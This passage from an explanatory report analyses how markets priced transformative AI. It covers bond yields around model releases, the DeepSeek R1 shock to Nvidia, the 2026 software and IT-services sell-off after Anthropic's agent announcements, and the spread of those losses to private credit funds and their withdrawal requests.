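Suppose γ is 2 and impatience is 1%. With expected growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%, the real rate is about 4.9%. If AI news raises expected growth to 3% but the standard deviation to 10%, the rate is 5.0%. Investors' view of the future would have changed greatly, but the interest rate would hardly have moved. Unlike the risk of extinction, the risk of a disaster that people survive can also lower rates, because they would need their savings afterwards.

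Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. New products can keep extra money valuable even to the rich. Someone who can afford everything on sale today might still save for a treatment that adds ten years to their life. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, though it would not apply to extinction.

Investors who expect transformative AI may also be unable to move the price. Betting on higher rates usually means selling borrowed bonds. If rates first fall by one percentage point, a fund of long inflation-protected bonds gains about 20%, and someone betting against it loses that much. They may have to close the bet before rates rise, and if AI kills everyone suddenly, they never collect. Chow and colleagues answered that these investors could still borrow and spend. That is sensible advice for an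 individual, but a market with about $17 trillion of privately held government bonds would move only if such borrowing were very large.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how interest rates changed around AI news, rather than interpreting their level. The 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. It uses yields on ordinary US government bonds lasting one to 30 years and inflation-protected ones lasting two to 20. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until it falls due, so yields fall when bond prices rise.

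Yields fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the many maturities tested, they found that the result was statistically significant for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release but not for windows of 30.

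They also checked whether each release was good or bad news about AI progress, using the website Metaculus's forecast of when "general artificial intelligence" would arrive. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress.

The equation makes this fall in yields look strange. If γ is 2, a fall of about 0.1 percentage points means that investors cut either their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a cut of almost 1.5 points in forecast growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that investors became so much gloomier about growth because AI was improving quickly.

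Andrews and Farboodi also found these numbers surprisingly large and considered other explanations. One is the unequal gains Maresca describes, and another is that AI enriches people who save much of their income and put some of it into bonds. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make US government debt safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default did not respond consistently to the releases. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that yields alone cannot show what they expect from it.

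Even that conclusion depends on the long windows. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period has only about 800, so the windows overlap. On January 27, 2025, fears about the Chinese company DeepSeek sent investors from technology shares into bonds, and the ten-year yield fell by about 0.1 points. That day is inside the windows of five releases by American companies. In a simple average over the 30 windows, it would contribute 0.017 points, or about a sixth of a 0.1-point fall.

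Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, used three-day windows instead. They estimated the natural rate, the real short-term rate investors expect once booms and slumps have passed. It fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around 26 AI releases, depending on the estimation model. The shorter windows make it less likely that unrelated news explains the whole pattern, but the two studies share most of their dates, and the three-day result is only borderline significant.

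Who captures the gains from AI may also affect interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi report that Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, whose weights companies keep private, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The equation would predict higher rates if people expect the benefits of open models to be shared more widely. But the study compares few releases, and open and closed models also differ in who makes them and how capable they are.

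### Why a 5% yield is not an AI forecast

By early December 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached about 5%. This may not be the rise Chow and colleagues said to watch for, because the figure isn't adjusted for expected inflation. The real yield would be 2.5% if investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, but 1.5% if they expected 3.5%. Oil prices had swung between roughly $72 and $114 a barrel since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates again to control inflation, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

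On December 4 the yield fell from 5.07% to 5.01% after a report that US employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Nvidia's shares fell 8% the same day over doubts about AI profits. Someone looking only for AI news could easily have attributed the fall in yields to those doubts.

Real rates had risen too. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real rate was 2.75% at the end of March, the highest in 20 to 25 years. A rise from 1.6% to that level would have cut the price of a fund of long inflation-protected bonds by roughly a fifth, so people who bet on higher rates in early 2023 were right about the direction. But Halperin thought the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation was probably the main cause of the rise since the pandemic. Christensen and Rudebusch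 found that the natural rate had risen by more than a point from its low, even though it fell around AI releases. News about government deficits explained only about a fifth of that rise, and they called the rest a puzzle.

AI probably raises interest rates in a more ordinary way, through borrowing. Companies that borrow to build data centers compete with everyone else for savings, which pushes up rates even if the data centers turn out to be a bad investment. Halperin cited a Meta bond of about $27 billion as an example. Halperin still saw no sign that investors expected economic growth of 30% or even 10%, but said expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

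### DeepSeek and Nvidia

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests and reportedly cost less than $6 million to train, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with US export limits.

A week later, on January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The Edge Singapore reported that the company lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US history at the time and more than twice the previous record of $279 billion. The main index of chip shares fell about 9%. Vistra, a power company whose shares had risen on hopes that it would supply data centers, fell 28%, while Salesforce, a software company that uses AI in its products, rose about 4%.

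These moves suggest that investors expected AI companies to need less computing. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* also cited fears of greater competition. Even a moderate form of either belief could justify the fall, since in the earlier example, lowering a firm's expected growth from 4% to 3% a year reduced its value by the same 17%.

But cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce demand for chips. Suppose a new method cuts the computing needed for each task by 90%. Total demand for computing then halves if people use AI five times as much, but doubles if they use it 20 times as much. Investors could infer something from R1's low cost about the computing needed for each task, but not about how much more people would use AI.

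The $5.6 million cost was also easy to misread because it covered only the final training run of V3, the earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek calculated it in its V3 report by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, so it was not comparable to an AI company's whole budget.

Demand for chips kept growing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $39 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $57 billion in the quarter ending that October, and its shares had recovered their losses from the DeepSeek shock by the summer. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies made $380 billion of capital investments in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. So far, investors who sold because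 they expected AI companies to buy fewer chips have been wrong. But the chips may not earn back their cost, and the paper warns that the buyers risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending.

The timing of the fall makes it hard to analyze with an event study. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in late December, a month earlier. It released R1 on a day when US markets were closed, and Nvidia's shares rose almost 7% over the next two trading days, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. A researcher using a two-day window would therefore have concluded that R1 was good news for Nvidia.

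Investors reacted only after more people had tried the model and outside analysts had written about it, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes. By January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store, and public attention peaked that day, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). The share price can't show whether investors needed a week to understand R1 or sold because they saw that everyone else had noticed it.

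In July 2026 another Chinese model, Kimi K3, produced a faster but smaller reaction than DeepSeek R1 had. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% between July 15 and 17, around the model's release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cautions that other important news came out during both episodes. K3 may have surprised investors less, or they may have learned from 2025 that cheaper models need not reduce demand for chips, much as gas shareholders seem to have learned from the panic of 1878.

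## January to March 2026: AI product announcements and the software sell-off

On January 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as reading a folder of contracts and drafting a summary. On January 30, Anthropic added 11 free plugins that adapt Cowork to jobs including legal review, sales, marketing and financial analysis. The S&P Software & Services Index fell 25% between Cowork's introduction and February 23, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* (2026). A strategist at the investment bank Jefferies called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), which is software rented over the internet.

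### The falls of February 3 and 4

The plugins came out on a Friday, and share prices fell most steeply the following Tuesday, February 3. RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14%, and its Dutch competitor Wolters Kluwer fell about 13%. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell almost 20%, and the financial data company FactSet fell 10.5%. These figures come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026).

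Published figures for the fall in the share price of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, range from 15% to 18%. Reuters and digit.fyi gave 18%, but Reuters published its figure before the market closed. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* gave 16%, and Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, gave about 15%.

Large software companies fell too. ServiceNow, whose software handles companies' internal requests, and Salesforce, whose software keeps track of customers, each lost about 7%. Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, lost nearly 11%. On Wednesday the selling reached Asia, where the Japanese IT company TIS fell almost 16%, India's Infosys 7.3% and China's Kingdee more than 12% (Lee and Salve, 2026, *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*).

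The wider market can't explain these falls, because the S&P 500 lost only 0.84% on Tuesday. The plugins are a plausible trigger for the legal companies' falls, since one plugin reviewed contracts. They are a weaker explanation for the other companies. The advertising group Publicis, for example, fell more than 9%, but it had just published its results.

The plugins also can't explain most of the losses that software shareholders had suffered by then. Lee and Salve reported that ServiceNow was down 28% for the year after Tuesday's fall, so it had already lost about 23% by Monday evening. By the same calculation, Salesforce had already lost about 20% and Intuit about 26%. Cowork may have caused part of this, but investors had been worrying about software for months. Information Age reported that in early February the sector index was about 25% below its October 2025 peak.

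*Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026), an article on the legal news site Artificial Lawyer, called the reaction to the plugins unreasonable. The product was modest. The plugins were sets of files for a preview version of Cowork that ran only on Apple computers, and Anthropic told users to have a lawyer check the results.

But a modest product can be evidence of what will follow. Legal work brought in about half of Thomson Reuters' revenue, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. If it also accounted for half of the company's value, a 16% fall in the shares means investors cut their valuation of the legal business by about a third. In the earlier example, a 5% yearly chance that AI halves a firm's earnings lowered its value by 27%. So investors could have made a cut this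 large without expecting the end of Westlaw. Morningstar also noted that the plugin threatened the company's tools for automating legal work more than its database. That is a reason to think a third was too much, although Thomson Reuters hoped those tools would bring growth.

### From insurance brokers to cybersecurity

Over the next three weeks investors sold one industry after another, often within a day of news about an AI product:

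| Date | Shares | Approximate fall that day | News that investors blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Insurance brokers: Willis Towers Watson, Gallagher, Aon | 9–12% | Insurify's app for comparing car insurance inside ChatGPT |
| February 10 | Wealth managers: Raymond James, LPL, Schwab | 7–9% | Altruist's AI tool for tax planning |
| February 11 | Property services: CBRE, JLL, Cushman & Wakefield | 12–14% | No single product |
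| February 12 | Freight brokers: C.H. Robinson, RXO | 15–20% | Algorhythm's claims for its freight-matching software |
| February 20 | Cybersecurity: CrowdStrike, Cloudflare, Okta | 8–9% | Anthropic's Claude Code Security |
| February 23 | IBM | 13% | Anthropic's COBOL tool, or an essay |

Some of the announcements that triggered the sell-off were very weak evidence of AI disruption. Algorhythm, which used to make karaoke machines and was worth only a few million dollars, said its software let customers handle three to four times as much freight without hiring more staff. Insurify's app compared car insurance for ordinary drivers, whereas Aon and Willis Towers Watson mainly arrange complicated insurance for large companies.

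After February 3, investors had seen how quickly others would sell a company that seemed replaceable. Each new announcement therefore gave them a reason to sell before others did, even though they may have learned little about freight or insurance from these products. This resembles a bank run, except that a listed company does not have to pay shareholders who sell.

### Why software was vulnerable

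Many software companies charge a yearly fee per seat, meaning each employee who uses the product. When AI lets a customer do the same work with fewer people, the customer buys fewer seats, even if it keeps using the software. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) gives the example of a company where 10 agents do the work of 100 people.

A software company's costs hardly fall when it sells fewer seats, because most of them come from writing the software. Suppose a company has revenue of $1,000 million and costs of $750 million. If it loses 10% of its seats and its costs stay the same, revenue falls to $900 million and profit falls 40%, from $250 million to $150 million.

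Customers might also write their own software. The coding-tool company Cursor replaced a content management system it rented from Sanity, and an employee wrote that this saved tens of thousands of dollars. Sanity replied that its product also helps people work together, which Cursor's replacement could not easily match. Even customers who stay can bargain for a lower price by threatening to build a replacement.

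High valuations made the shares more sensitive to such fears. Investors had paid extra for software companies because subscriptions made their future revenue seem predictable. A Schroders analyst told Reuters that this "visibility premium" was eroding. Dubach reports that large US software companies traded at 32.4 times the next year's expected earnings in March, after much of the fall. If they paid out all their earnings, the constant-growth formula would give a gap of about 3.1 percentage points between the discount rate and expected growth. Before a 25% fall, the multiple would have been about 43 and the gap about 2.3 points. A drop of 0.8 points in expected yearly growth would therefore lower the price by a quarter, with no change in next year's earnings.

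Software companies can respond by charging for completed work, such as each customer question an agent answers. That could open a larger market because businesses spend far more on office workers than on software. But an extra user of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, while an agent incurs computing costs with every task. Revenue from agents can therefore grow while profit margins shrink, as 刘 (2026) points out in *AI软件股冰火两重天，华尔街担忧SaaS被颠覆*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

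### IBM and two explanations for one day

IBM's shares fell 13% on Monday, February 23, their steepest daily drop since 2000. Reuters linked the drop to Anthropic's statement that its coding agent could modernize programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Banks and insurers still run many COBOL programs on IBM mainframes, partly because rewriting them is slow and risky. If AI made rewriting cheap, some of these customers could leave IBM.

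Another explanation is an essay that the small firm Citrini Research had published the day before, a work of fiction about a 2028 economy wrecked by AI agents. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had partly caused that week's market fall.

Timing cannot distinguish these explanations, because Monday morning was investors' first chance to act on either. But the COBOL news was not entirely new. Anthropic had held an online presentation about updating banks' old systems in August 2025, and IBM had been selling an AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023. Investors who sold on Monday had probably just noticed an existing capability, or expected others to notice it.

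The two explanations imply different effects on other companies. A cheap way to rewrite COBOL should hurt firms paid to maintain it but help banks, which would save money. A collapse in office jobs would hurt banks too, because customers could not repay their loans.

### An event study of AI-agent announcements

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) measured how these groups of companies reacted, using share prices from June 2025 to March 2026. The sample has 31 US-listed companies. Eight are service vendors, such as IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, that earn money from maintaining or updating old systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. The other seven, the comparison group, are large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

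Gong calculated abnormal returns relative to the average of the comparison group, not the whole market, and estimated each company's usual relation to that group from roughly 120 to 20 trading days before each event. The table adds up the abnormal returns from the day before each event to the day after it:

| Event | Service vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 27: Anthropic presentation on coding agents for service firms | −2.2% | −1.0% |
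| February 24: reports of IBM's fall | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| March 5: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Investors appear to have sold carefully in February. Shares of the vendors that AI threatened most directly fell by far the most, even though trading volume rose about as much in the comparison group. IBM does not account for the whole decline. Even if its entire 13% loss counted as abnormal, the other seven vendors must have lost an average of about 5% over the three days.

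But most of the fall came before Gong's event date. When the window starts on February 24 instead of the day before, the vendors' abnormal return is only −0.9%. About 5.5 of the 6.4 percentage points came on February 23, when investors were also reacting to the Citrini essay. Gong also chose to focus on this event partly because it separated the groups most strongly, and choosing an event that way makes a sharp fall more likely to appear in the results.

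Financial companies lost 2.6%, all of it on February 23, although Gong had predicted that cheaper modernization might help them. That loss fits the essay, or a general fear of AI, better than it fits the COBOL explanation. The companies' reports to regulators also give the COBOL explanation little support. Gong scored each report by how often it used terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe", and companies with higher scores did not reliably fall more. Service vendors fell 2.6 percentage points more than other companies, but that estimate was only 1.95 times its standard error, which makes its statistical significance borderline.

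The results for March 5 are even less certain. Gong suggests that investors had shifted their attention from what AI could do to how hard it would be for banks to reorganize around it. But the United States and Israel had attacked Iran less than a week earlier, and bank shares could have fallen for many other reasons.

Gong calls the exercise exploratory and lists the small sample and the simple comparison group among its limits. Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe and Intuit, which were at the center of the software sell-off, make up more than half of the comparison group. If a vendor's shares normally move one for one with the group, and the vendor falls 10% while the group falls 6%, the study records an abnormal loss of only 4%. The group's own abnormal return is zero by construction, so the study can show that investors treated vendors differently from software companies, but not whether they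 sold software companies indiscriminately.

### Did investors tell companies apart?

Investors distinguished between industries. Chip shares rallied on February 6 and 9 while software shares remained far below their peak, and the S&P 500 as a whole barely fell. Borri and colleagues found gains for companies with high AI betas around a set of releases that includes two from February 2026.

Investors seem to have made fewer distinctions within software. Dubach separates systems of record, which hold a company's accounts or customer data and are risky to replace, from systems of engagement, such as tools for making content or answering simple questions, where the user interface is most of the product. Investors marked down both kinds, although an AI agent can replace an interface much more easily than twenty years of accounts.

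Some of this selling was probably mechanical. Investors often trade software shares through exchange-traded funds, and selling a fund puts downward pressure on the price of every share it holds, whatever each company's prospects. Dubach reports that the largest software fund, IGV, had its busiest trading day in 25 years, and that JPMorgan analysts blamed automated selling and funds cutting their positions. The heavy trading could reflect forced selling, but investors who had changed their minds about software would also have sold the fund.

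Cybersecurity is the clearest case of investors distinguishing poorly between companies that compete with a new AI product and companies that don't. Claude Code Security searches a company's own code for weaknesses, while CrowdStrike mostly watches customers' computers for intruders and Okta controls who can log in. Better tools for finding weaknesses could also help attackers, which would make CrowdStrike's and Okta's services more valuable.

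### Whether both fears can be right

In February investors also worried that the companies spending heavily on AI would never earn the money back. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought this inconsistent with the fall in software shares, an argument Dubach summarizes as "Both cannot be true." If businesses are using AI tools to replace software on a large scale, those tools must be earning the owners of the data centers enough to repay their spending.

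The argument assumes that the maker of a useful technology keeps the gains. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on software, and AI agents could do the same job using computing that costs $20 million to run. If only one company sells such agents, it might charge $90 million. Software companies would lose $100 million of revenue, and the AI company would have $70 million a year left to pay for its data centers.

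If several AI companies sell nearly identical agents, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to $20 million. Software companies still lose $100 million, customers save nearly $80 million, and the AI companies have almost nothing left to recover what they spent on data centers. Both fears then come true even though the technology works well.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) also argues that the makers of a very productive technology may not capture the returns from it. Peterson calculates how much annual revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify what investors paid for their shares in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. If OpenAI eventually keeps 40% of its revenue as cash and investors discount at 15%, it would need about $800 billion a year. If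 competition reduces that share to 25%, it would need about $1.3 trillion.

Customers will receive the gains, though, only if software companies also face strong competition. Otherwise those companies can use cheap AI themselves and keep the savings. *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, which Henriques (2026) wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian, argues that Salesforce will do this because AI models are becoming interchangeable, while customer records are scarce and hard to move. If this is right, investors should worry about AI builders but not about Salesforce.

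Uncertainty can also keep the shares of both AI builders and software companies well below their best-case value. Suppose an AI builder is worth 100 if AI pays off and 20 if it doesn't, while a software company is worth 40 if AI pays off and 100 if it doesn't. With even odds, the AI builder is worth 60 and the software company 70, although only one of them will end up at its low value. But this does not explain why both would fall on the same news. If the chance that AI pays off rises to 60%, the AI builder's value rises to 68 and the software company's falls to 64.

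Nvidia fell 2.8% and Microsoft fell 2.9% on February 3. News that AI tools would be good but cheap could have caused both declines, and Anthropic was giving the plugins away. A general retreat from technology shares could also have caused them. Microsoft is hard to classify because it charges per user for software and also spends heavily on data centers.

Arya's argument rules out believing both that AI agents are useless and that they will ruin Salesforce. But investors who expected good agents, strong competition and low profits were not contradicting themselves.

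### The marked-down companies in late 2026

The software index reached its low in April, more than 26% below its level in late January. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reports that by October 6 the index was up 5% for the year and at its highest since November 2025. Recovering from a 26% fall takes a 35% rise, so anyone who sold at the low missed a gain of at least that much.

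Better results explain part of the recovery. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. That increases expected 2026 earnings by about 6%, far less than the rise in share prices. Investors must also have become more hopeful about later years, lowered the discount rate, or bought shares that others had been forced to sell.

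Performance also varied widely within the index. Shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled by October, so selling cybersecurity shares in February was a serious mistake. In MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026), an analyst said investors had gone from seeing cybersecurity as threatened by AI to seeing it as a "critical requirement for AI adoption".

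ServiceNow's shares almost recovered and then fell again. Its third-quarter revenue rose 20.5% from a year earlier, and it raised its full-year subscription forecast, according to 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3净利润同比下滑近45%至2.77亿美元 股价盘后跌超18%* (2026). But it expected growth in revenue already under contract for the next 12 months to slow from 20.5% to 18.5%. The shares were down about 19% before trading opened on October 29, according to Moadel's *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target* (2026), and more than 24% during the day, according to 钛媒体's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*. They closed 27% lower at $109.67, according to AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report; Pomerantz opened investor investigation* (2026), which took the figure from a law firm's press release.

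AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) reports that ServiceNow's shares had fallen to $87.61 by November 20, down 42.8% for the year. These prices imply that the shares were down only about 2% for the year just before the company's October results. A two-point slowdown in contract growth would lower next year's revenue by only about 2%, so investors who cut the share price by 27% had evidently lowered their expectations for many later years as well. They may have taken the slowdown as the first sign of the damage they had feared in February.

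Salesforce's shares were just as unstable. *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that they rose more than 20% on August 27, after the company reported 11% revenue growth and a wider partnership with Anthropic. On November 17 they fell 9.45% without any news from the company. AktienCheck lists two reported explanations: fears that software was open to misuse by AI, and fund managers selling software shares to make room for Anthropic's new shares. The second would mean the shares fell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

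In early December Salesforce reported quarterly revenue of $11.63 billion, up 13%, but forecast growth of only 8% to 10% for the next quarter. The shares sank more than 10% in after-hours trading, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*. 刘 calculated that growth would have been about 9% without Informatica, a company Salesforce had bought. Two days later, Lange (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* that the shares were down 30% for the year. They had already lost 26% by February 3.

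Investors who feared that software revenue would soon collapse have been wrong so far. Those who expected slower growth at companies that charge per user have a better case, and results at Snowflake, which charges for the computing its customers use, support it. Snowflake's revenue grew 43% in the quarter to October, and existing customers were spending 29% more than a year before. AI agents query its databases as people do, so more agents can mean more revenue. Even so, its gross margin on products fell from 76% to 72.6%, partly because AI work is less profitable. The comparison with Salesforce is only suggestive, since Snowflake is also smaller and sells a different product.

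Some companies that sell AI also struggled. C3.ai, which has specialized in AI software for businesses for years, reported a 29% fall in revenue and withdrew its forecast for the year.

Long contracts may also be delaying a fall in revenue. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, called its seats "durable" and said that customers were signing longer contracts. If every customer has a three-year contract, a third of them renew each year, and each cuts its seats by 30% at renewal, revenue falls by 10% in the first year. Higher prices or an acquisition could hide that. The research firm Gartner estimated in July that AI agents could put up to $234 billion of yearly spending on business software at risk by 2030, about a fifth of the total. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects software companies to face the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centers could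 make AI coding a bigger threat to them.

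## February to December 2026: software loans and withdrawals from private credit funds

Many software companies belong to private equity firms and have no listed shares for worried investors to sell. The firms bought them partly with borrowed money, much of it from private credit funds. By the end of 2025, these funds had more than $500 billion on loan to software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, up from almost $8 billion in 2015. That was 19% of all direct loans, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026).

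The fall in software shares soon spread to the shares of lenders. Between October 2025 and February 2026, software shares lost almost 30%, and shares of business development companies (BDCs) lost about 10% on average. BDCs with many software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with few.

### How much software lending there is

KBRA DLD's *SaaS borrowers account for just 8% of 2025 private credit loans* (2026) gives a much smaller figure. It found that SaaS companies received 8% of the $327 billion in private loans that KBRA DLD recorded in 2025, and 9% of the $1 trillion in its historical database.

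The two sources count different loans. KBRA DLD counted only US direct loans to SaaS companies owned by private equity firms and put other software companies in a separate category. If $500 billion is 19% of the BIS total, that total is about $2.6 trillion, so BIS must have included far more lenders. The best figures for the funds that investors tried to leave in 2026 come from the funds' own reports to regulators. BIS found that SaaS companies received over 15% of BDC loans in 2025, and software of all kinds makes up about 20% of the average portfolio at BDCs that offer regular withdrawals.

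If lenders eventually lose 10% of what they lent to SaaS companies, they lose about $50 billion by the BIS count but $9 billion by KBRA DLD's. At that loss rate, a fund with 19% of its loans in SaaS loses 1.9% of its portfolio, and one with 9% loses 0.9%. If the fund has borrowed as much as its investors put in, those losses are 3.8% and 1.8% of the investors' money. The choice of definition therefore greatly changes the estimated loss across the economy, but by itself it doesn't determine whether a typical fund survives.

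Both counts may also be too narrow, because AI could hurt borrowers that don't sell software. In January, UBS estimated that 25% to 35% of private credit portfolios faced a high risk of AI disruption, mostly in technology and business services, according to Quartz (2026).

### Lower values for the same loans

A 10% fall in BDC shares is too large for software loans alone to explain. A typical BDC gets about half of its money from shareholders and half from borrowing (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2025, *Stress Testing Private Credit*). For every $100 of loans, shareholders have about $50 at stake, and a 10% fall costs them $5. If $20 of the loans went to software companies and investors expected losses nowhere else, they expected to lose a quarter of that $20. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, more than 40% of software borrowers would have to default to cause that loss.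 No forecaster has suggested anything close to that, so investors must also have worried about other loans or wanted a higher return for holding any of the loans.

Differences between BDCs are better evidence of AI fears. MSCI's *Run Risk or Rational Repricing?* reports that its index of listed BDCs had fallen 11% by March 11, and that funds with more software loans generally fell further. Investors had been less selective in 2025, when the bankruptcies of the car lender Tricolor and the car-parts maker First Brands raised doubts about lending standards across private credit.

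The funds marked down their own loans more slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, BDCs reduced the value of loans with a total face value of $9 billion, and information technology did worst, according to Octus (2026), a credit research firm. That is under 2% of the roughly $569 billion in assets BDCs held, and the losses were smaller still, since few of those loans would have become worthless. Octus also found that 32 borrowers, owing $1.3 billion, had begun adding some or all of their interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash.

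CLOs can pass on a shock even while every borrower keeps paying. When a typical CLO tests whether its loans cover the claims it has sold, it can count loans rated CCC, one of the lowest grades short of default, at full value only up to about 7.5% of its pool. It must count any excess at market price.

Suppose a CLO holds $500 million of loans, has sold $460 million of claims that the test protects, and must keep the loans at 105% of those claims, or $483 million. Rating agencies then downgrade enough software borrowers to raise the CCC share to 17.5%. That exceeds the 7.5% limit by 10% of the pool, or $50 million. If the excess loans trade at 60 cents on the dollar, they count as $30 million, so the pool counts as $480 million and fails the test. The manager must then stop paying the lowest-ranked holders and use their interest to repay the highest-ranked ones.

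A manager who expects this has a reason to sell weak software loans early and to refuse new ones. But holders of CLO claims can't withdraw their money, so a CLO doesn't have to sell loans to raise cash. Its limits also depend on ratings, which usually change later than prices.

### Investors ask for their money back

Unlisted BDCs came under more pressure. In February the manager Blue Owl permanently ended ordinary withdrawals from its fund OBDC II. It sold about a third of the fund's loans to institutional investors to return 30% of each investor's capital by the end of March. The buyers paid the full value the fund had recorded for the loans. Moody's took this as a sign that the loans were sound, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Ratings firms allay fears over Blue Owl’s BDC* (2026). The sale price is reasonable evidence of that, though managers can usually choose which loans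 to offer.

Investors asked to withdraw more than $15 billion from unlisted BDCs in the first quarter. The funds paid out about $7 billion and raised about $5 billion, the first time withdrawals had exceeded new money, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit BDC Redemptions Exceed Fundraising for First Time* (2026). Blackstone's fund, the largest, received requests for 7.9% of its shares and paid them all. PGIM's *Investors at the Private Credit Gate* describes one manager, evidently Blackstone, using the resources of the firm and its partners to meet the requests. In the second quarter, requests at the same fund reached about 10%, and Blackstone capped withdrawals at the usual 5%.

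Withdrawal requests averaged 10.3% of shares in the second quarter and 9.8% in the third, according to the rating agency Fitch (Kelly, 2026, *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*). The investment bank Stanger, which uses a different set of funds and measures requests against net assets, put the third quarter at 11.5%, down from 12.7%. Investors in Stanger's set of 19 funds asked for $13.8 billion and got about 40% of it, leaving $8.2 billion unpaid (*KKR’s K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests*, 2026).

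Requests varied widely around these averages. Wang found in *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2* that the median fund received requests for only about 3.2% of its shares in the second quarter. AltsWire reported requests for 16.8% of shares at Apollo's fund and 4.5% at Oaktree's. In the third quarter, six of the funds Fitch follows received requests for less than 5% of their shares.

The quarterly figures also count many investors more than once. If a fund receives requests to redeem 10% of its shares and pays half of them, investors can resubmit the other half the next quarter. The fund would then report requests for about 5% of its shares even if nobody else wanted to leave. The last column below shows estimated new requests, assuming that investors resubmitted all unpaid second-quarter requests in the third quarter and that the fund sold no new shares.

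| Fund | Requests, second quarter | Requests, third quarter | Estimated new requests, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Owl Technology Income | 38.1% | 39.0% | 4.2% |
| Blue Owl Credit Income | 18.8% | 16.8% | 2.3% |
| Blackstone Private Credit | about 10% | about 10% | about 5% |
| Goldman Sachs's GS Credit | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

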